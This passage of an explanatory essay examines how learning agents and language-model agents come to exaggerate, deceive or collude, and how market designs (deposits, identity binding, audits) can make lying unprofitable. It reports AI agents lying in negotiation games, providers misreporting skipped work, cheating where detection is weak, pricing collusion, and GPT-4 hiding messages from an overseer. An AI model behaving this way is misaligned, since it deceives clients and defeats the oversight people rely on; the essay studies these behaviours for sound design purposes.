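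When both sides wanted the same thing, the adviser learned to share nearly everything, even if it began by babbling. The researchers scored outcomes from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation, and proved that any policy the learner settles on in this set-up scores at least 0.98. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995.

The babbling equilibrium is unstable here. Suppose the adviser happens to send one message slightly more often when the number is 0.8. The receiver responds to that message with a slightly higher choice, which suits the adviser when the number is 0.8 and hurts it when the number is low. The adviser therefore sends the message more often when the number is 0.8 and less often when it is low, so the message comes to indicate a high number. This depends on the receiver detecting tiny changes in the adviser's behavior, which a receiver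 that was itself learning by trial and error might miss.

No simulation reached full revelation, including those that began with it, because the adviser explores by sometimes sending random messages. Suppose it reports the true number 90% of the time and sends a random message 10% of the time. A report of 0.90 might be random, so the receiver's best estimate is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86. If the number really is 0.90, the adviser does better by reporting 0.95, because the receiver will then choose 0.905. The adviser learns to exaggerate even though both agents do best when the receiver chooses the true number. It then starts to send the same message for different extreme numbers, and may continue to do so after it has almost stopped exploring. When exploration declined very slowly, however, the adviser nearly always found full revelation eventually.

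Exploration can be even more harmful in a market that punishes liars, because buyers can't tell a random false message from a deliberate one.

With a bias, the learner never settled. Calvano and colleagues proved that none of the model's equilibria can be the end point of learning once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring numbers. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser lumped the highest numbers together and kept changing its messages for the rest:

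1. The adviser wants a higher choice, so for each number it starts using the message that used to mean a slightly higher one.
2. The receiver notices and lowers its interpretation of every message.
3. The message that used to mean the lowest number falls out of use, except in random exploration, so the receiver comes to read it as "about average".
4. The adviser starts using that message for numbers near the middle, and the process begins again.

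At almost any moment, most of the lower numbers have their own message, so the receiver learns more than in the best equilibrium. For a continuous range of numbers, that equilibrium has only two cells at either of these biases. The sender and receiver also both earn more than they would in that equilibrium.

The adviser always tries to exaggerate but deceives nobody, because the receiver always knows what the messages currently mean. If receivers adapted more slowly, the adviser would exploit their outdated interpretation, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication could become more extreme or collapse into babbling. But they cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learned and still shared a good deal of information, so collapse isn't inevitable.

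The language models that revealed more than the equilibrium allows aren't evidence of the same process, since they had no feedback to learn from.

### Deceivers and sceptics

Unlike these learners, the agents in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reason about what their partners are thinking. A buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. Its reward is how much it likes the fruit minus the distance it walked. The seller, which knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes, watches this choice and then sets both fruits' prices for a later purchase. The values the buyer places on the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

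The researchers made the agents more sophisticated one step at a time.

- **A naive buyer** ignores the seller and usually takes a fruit if it likes it more than its distance. If it walks 8 steps to the apple, the seller can infer that the apple is worth at least 8 to it, and charges just under 8.
- **A deceptive buyer** predicts that inference. Suppose it values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, with the orange 9 steps away and the apple 1. Walking to the orange would earn it 0.5 but push the orange's price up to nearly 9. Taking the apple earns −0.5, and the seller then charges less for the orange.
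- **A sceptical seller** expects this trick. It learns nothing from the purchase of a very close fruit and prices both fruits equally.
- **A buyer that expects scepticism** finds little left to exploit, and behaves much like the deceptive buyer.

The agents deceive and become suspicious because each maximises its own payoff while predicting the other's reasoning, not because anyone programmed them to. The deceptive buyer misleads the seller without sending any false message.

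The gains from deeper reasoning levelled off quickly in this game because scepticism removed most of the opportunities. But each agent assumes that its partner reasons exactly one step less deeply than itself, so a sceptical seller disregards useful information from a naive buyer who isn't hiding anything. In earlier work by Alon and colleagues on a repeated game, agents that overestimated their partners stopped trusting them and earned less.

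These agents calculate their moves within a single encounter and learn nothing from one encounter to the next. The model shows how agents that can predict each other deceive and show scepticism, but it does not test whether they would learn to do so by trial and error. Deep reasoning also requires a lot of calculation, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### From small learners to language models

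Language models already know what "this battery holds 95%" means and don't start by sending random messages, so a population of them is unlikely to get stuck in babbling just because nobody has given the words a meaning. They also bring habits from training, which may put them on either side of a threshold before the first round. Some of these habits fade with experience, as GPT's and Claude's did in the ten-round public goods game.

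A Q-learner may need thousands of games to change its behaviour, while a language model can change after reading one sentence about the last round. But if that lesson is stored only in the prompt or in notes, deleting the text returns the model to its earlier behaviour. Selection among fixed models, as in CoopEval, changes which behaviours are common in the population without changing any of the models.

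Ying and colleagues let agents in the Bidding Arena rewrite their own strategies once, and the bidders adapted only through text. When the prompt didn't mention deception, the share of turns containing a lie rose for all six models, to between 48 and 78%. This resembles a population that starts on the dishonest side and moves further from honesty, although the arena had no penalty for lying.

The agents' written reflections also predicted their behaviour poorly. With guidance towards honesty, Qwen resolved in about 90% of cases to stop deceiving, and Kimi in about 60%, but agents with this guidance still lied often. After guidance towards deception, Gemini and Qwen failed to recognise about 30% of their own lies when they reviewed what they had said, and an agent that learns from such reviews can't correct the lies it misses.

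The results for small learners probably apply more directly when developers train a model's weights on rewards from other agents. El and Zou trained models this way with simulated audiences, and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose. But the model already has habits when this training begins, so its starting point matters at least as much as a Q-learner's.

An honest starting point is more fragile when many agents run the same model. In the example market, honest sellers need a 37.5% share to earn as much as liars. Suppose 50% of sellers are honest, including 40% who run the same model. If an update causes that model to lie, the honest share falls to 10% at once. The remaining honest sellers then earn less than the liars, even though the market's rules haven't changed.

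## Building these features into markets and networks of AI agents

The operator of a market for AI agents can rarely retrain them, because most of them belong to other people. But it can control who may open an account, what goes on the account's record, which agents meet, when money changes hands, which claims it checks, and what an agent forfeits when it leaves.

### A market for bookkeeping agents

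Suppose companies use a platform to hire AI agents that match invoices to bank payments. The client pays 10 for a job and the computing costs 6, so a trusted provider earns v = 4. A provider that checks one invoice in six but reports checking them all saves g = 5. The client finds out only if an error surfaces later, which happens with probability q = 0.2. After each job there is another with probability δ = 0.9. Clients give a provider they distrust only simple jobs that they can check themselves, which earn it u = 1. A new account costs 2.

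Lying pays if an exposed provider can open a new account for 2. A lie gains the provider 5 and has a 0.2 chance of being exposed. Without the option of a new account, exposure would cost the provider 0.9 × 3/0.1 = 27 in future income, so a lie would lose it 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 on average, slightly more than it gains. With that option, the expected loss is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, a model of automated trade, Xie (2026) also notes that the penalty can't exceed the cost of a new identity.

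An account fee of 25 would be just enough to deter the lie, but it would take more than half of the 40 that an honest provider earns over an average of ten jobs. The platform could instead make each operator prove who it is, at a one-off cost of, say, 1, and refuse a second account to anyone exposed as a liar. The expected loss from a lie would then be 5.4 again.

Now suppose clients also complain about 2% of honest jobs, by mistake, and a single complaint ruins a provider's name. About one honest provider in six would lose its good name at some point. A good name that honesty protects less well is also worth less, so the expected loss from a lie falls to 4.1 and lying pays again. The platform has at least three remedies:

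- It can stop sending any work to providers with a complaint, which lowers u to 0. This deters the lie, but the unlucky sixth of honest providers lose all their income.
- It can repeat 10% of jobs at random, at a cost of 6 each. This catches more liars and clears some honest providers, but costs 0.6 per job.
- It can repeat only the jobs that clients complain about. If all providers are honest, that is 2% of jobs, or 0.12 per job, and mistaken complaints no longer harm anyone.

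In the table, every provider pays the same share of the checking costs, so these don't change the gap between v and u.

| Design | Expected loss from a lie worth 5 | Honest provider's expected income |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts cost 2 | 0.4 | 38 |
| New accounts cost 25 | 5.0 | 15 |
| Identity check, no mistaken complaints | 5.4 | 39 |
| Identity check, 2% mistaken complaints | 4.1 | 34.4 |
| The same, and no work after a complaint | 5.5 | 32.9 |
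| The same, with 10% random audits instead | 6.1 | 28.8 |
| The same, with repeats of disputed jobs instead | 5.4 | 37.8 |

Repeating disputed jobs is clearly the best of these, as long as a repeat shows who is right.

It doesn't deter a provider that is about to shut down and has no future income to lose. To deter such a provider, the platform has to hold a deposit until clients have had time to complain. With q = 0.2, the deposit must be at least 25, more than six jobs' profit, although the client's payment of 10 can count toward it if the provider waits until then to be paid. Randomly auditing 30% of jobs would reduce the required deposit to 11.4 but would cost 1.8 per job, nearly half an honest provider's profit.

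The deposit also allows somewhat larger jobs. A provider that plans to stay now risks losing 25 + 27 = 52, so its expected loss is 10.4, which is enough to deter a lie on a job twice the usual size. A job ten times the usual size would need a much larger deposit or a more thorough check.

### Identifiers and certificates

The bookkeeping platform depends on identifying who is behind an account. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose doing this with shared systems outside the agents. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras.

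Three of their proposals concern identity. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. *Certification* lets somebody vouch for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry its certificates. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) had proposed identifying individual copies, down to a single chat session, because two copies of the same model may have different users and behave differently.

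To deter dishonesty, an agent's record should follow its operator, who could otherwise escape a bad reputation by discarding that copy of the agent and using another. Clients also need to know whether the software has changed since it earned its record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a review of payment systems for agents, therefore recommends an identity that links the operator, the software version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour.

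Chan and colleagues also describe *rollbacks*, which undo an agent's actions, and devices that enforce agreements. Rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them, whereas an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. These ideas are still mostly proposals. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

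Certificates have a discouraging precedent. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it verified their policies, but Chan and colleagues cite research showing it often made no checks. Another study they cite found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A seal granted without checks may appeal most to sites that have trouble winning trust in other ways.

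### What the public registries contain

ERC-8004, the standard for public registers of AI agents, has separate parts for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. When Xiong and colleagues collected their data in May 2026, the part for independent checks wasn't yet running on any of the blockchains they studied. The identity registers held 173,473 entries, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025, since updated) counted 530,266 entries on 16 blockchains by September 2026, but cautions that the cost of creating an entry limits how much the entry means.

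The ratings would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. Reviewers use the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. The average of an agent's ratings may therefore be meaningless.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each kind of rating, proof of payment with each review, and a cost of rating that grows with the reviewer's influence. They would also count accounts with a common source of funds as one, and cap what any one reviewer can contribute, since one account rated the same agent 1,181 times. They haven't built or tested these changes. ERC-8004 currently provides records without the features that made them effective in the bookkeeping market, because new accounts cost almost nothing and nobody has to check a complaint.

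### Experimental marketplaces

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's simulated market, has almost the opposite features. Language-model agents acting for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. The researchers left refunds, reviews and ratings for later versions, and the agents learned nothing from earlier purchases. The experiments can therefore show whether buyers fall for lies, but not whether lying is profitable for businesses over time.

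In one experiment, a business added false claims to its description, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide, "50,000+ satisfied customers", or a warning that nearby restaurants were contaminated. Almost none of this affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI's older GPT-4o and two small open models paid the business more often when it made such claims.

Every buyer model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases, which would undermine partner choice. If buyers don't compare offers, a seller gains more by answering quickly than by being reliable. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A platform might do better to hold back all offers until a deadline and then show a few of them together, with the sellers' records. Newer models may compare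 offers more carefully.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, from December 2025, Claude agents interviewed the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated 186 deals for real goods worth just over $4,000 in total. According to NDTV, the 69 participants each had $100 to spend and were buying from coworkers. A seller who lied about an item would have had to face the buyer at the office, so the experiment's success is weak evidence about markets between strangers.

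Two other designs focus on checking sellers' claims. *LLM eBay* (2026) describes a market for customised language models in which each seller states its model's style. The platform then tests the model with secret prompts, so the seller can't tailor its claim to the test. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that buyers' agents pay small sums for verified facts about a product. Independent reviewers would lose standing and income if later outcomes contradicted their testimony.

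### Proof of the right claim

A check restores trust only if it covers the claim the two sides disagree about. Xie's model shows why. Suppose a seller's agent estimates that a laptop is worth 1,000 to a buyer, and its rule is to leave the buyer 20% of the value, so it asks for 800. The buyer's agent follows the same rule but estimates the value at 900, so it will pay no more than 720, and no sale takes place.

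The two agents disagree about the laptop's value. Evidence of what the seller knows might raise the buyer's estimate, but proof that the seller applied its rule wouldn't help. If the buyer instead suspects that the seller ignores its rule and charges whatever it can get, the buyer needs proof that the seller applied the rule rather than evidence about the laptop's value.

Xie works through an example in which the seller can price flexibly or promise restraint, and the buyer can demand a large or a small share of the value. Without proof of the seller's rule, the seller prices flexibly and the buyer demands a large share. With proof, the seller is restrained and the buyer demands a small share. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, including the value of better relations later, and the buyer's rises from 0.244 to 0.555.

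The seller gains 0.245 from the proof, so it would pay at most that much, even though the two sides together gain 0.556. If proof costs 0.4, the seller won't provide it, though both would be better off if they shared the expense. Sellers can also provide too much proof. Evidence that a buyer values a product highly may only justify a higher price for a sale that would have happened anyway.

The model is theoretical, and the example is sensitive to small changes in one value. The buyer loses 0.223 by using its strict policy, partly because the policy sometimes rejects good offers. Both sides change their policies only if this loss is between about 0.220 and 0.228. Outside this range, proof still restrains the seller, but the buyer's policy stays the same.

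Experiments with language models also suggest that more information isn't always better. In the simulated markets of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents missed beneficial trades when they had too little information, but extra detail could make them compete harder over who got the gains.

### Where incentives fall short

The bookkeeping market's detection rate of 20% is an average, and a provider that learns may discover which jobs fall below it. Suppose clients notice skipped work in 30% of domestic jobs but only 5% of foreign ones. A lie then loses the provider 8.1 on average in a domestic job and 1.35 in a foreign one. The provider will learn to cheat only on foreign jobs, while its overall record still looks good. Similarly, the language models in Yang and colleagues' marketplace stopped inventing product features only where lying reduced their sales.

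The platform can respond by auditing about 14% of foreign jobs, at a cost of 0.85 per job. The provider must not be able to tell which jobs are audited, which is why *LLM eBay* keeps its test prompts secret. But auditing doesn't help with claims that nobody can test, such as an adviser's claim that it recommended what it thought best.

Agents can also mislead without lying. A provider might truthfully report that it "reviewed all 500 invoices" when it only glanced at the totals. The platform could require a more exact statement, such as "matched every invoice to a payment", but it can't anticipate every evasion. It could instead make providers pay for errors they miss, whatever they reported. That removes the benefit of both lies and misleading truths, but honest providers also have to pay for their mistakes.

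A third problem is that records and repeated dealings help agents keep all sorts of promises, including a promise between two sellers not to undercut each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms became common from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The algorithms had apparently learned to keep prices high, though they were much simpler than today's language models.

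Agents don't always collude, though. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that some groups of language-model sellers approached monopoly prices while others settled at the competitive level. The competitive groups could see summaries of past prices and their rivals' prices, which seems to have made it harder to coordinate on high ones. A designer therefore has to test how each piece of information affects prices. Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to detect collusion, because agents can hide messages in ordinary text. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

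Records also threaten privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people could expose users to attackers and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold people's identities and reveal them only when necessary, for instance in a legal dispute. This would be enough for the bookkeeping platform, which needs to stop an operator from registering twice but doesn't need to tell clients who the operator is. Hammond and colleagues also recommend research on cryptographic ways to monitor agents without exposing their data.

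The platform's power as record keeper is harder to limit. A bookkeeping provider loses 27 when it loses its good reputation, so the platform could demand almost that much to leave the reputation intact. The larger the loss that deters lying, the more the platform can demand. Providers would be safer if they could take their records to another platform, but a record has to mean the same thing on both platforms. Among agents registered on several blockchains, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on one blockchain and its scores on another.

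### CICERO and training for honesty

If incentives can't cover every claim, developers might train agents to be honest even when lying would benefit them. An early test was Meta's CICERO, a 2022 program that negotiated in English with human players of Diplomacy. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average. CICERO chose its moves first and then wrote messages to fit them, so each message was supposed to reflect its plan at the time, though the plan could still change before the move.

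CICERO's honesty is disputed. In their 2023 survey of AI deception, Park, Goldstein and colleagues described a game in which CICERO, playing France, arranged with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England. If that account is right, at least some of CICERO's false messages weren't just changes of plan.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, compared CICERO with people more systematically. In about two dozen games, human players marked the messages they considered lies, and the researchers compared what players had promised with what they did. CICERO won nearly every game and was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. The researchers also note that some top players deceive others without saying anything untrue, so a count of lies would not include this kind of deception.

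It is tempting to conclude that an honest agent can win a game that rewards betrayal, but talking seems to have contributed little to CICERO's success. The researchers ran 180 games between copies of the program, in which only three of the seven players could send messages. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 to a player's final count of supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The margin of error ran from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of an average country added 2.8. An agent that wins by tactics gives up little by being honest, whereas a salesperson whose income depends on being believed may give up a great deal. (Messages may matter more against humans than against copies.)

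Training and incentives can partly replace each other. In the bookkeeping market, a provider that cares only about profit is honest if clients detect at least 18.5% of lies. A provider trained to refuse any lie with a net gain below 2 would stay honest if clients detected 11%. The language models in Shi and colleagues' one-round games showed some restraint of this kind when breaking a promise would hurt the group.

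But the operator chooses which agent to run. When new accounts cost 2, a dishonest provider makes about 4.6 more per job than an honest one, which more than doubles its profit. Operators would have a strong reason to replace honest agents with dishonest ones, or to retrain them to lie. Honesty that comes from training is therefore unlikely to last in a market where lying pays well, and a platform can't rely on it for agents it didn't train. Where a claim can be checked, making lying unprofitable first is safer. For claims nobody can check, training may be the only protection, though the platform can at least limit how much a client stakes on any one of them.
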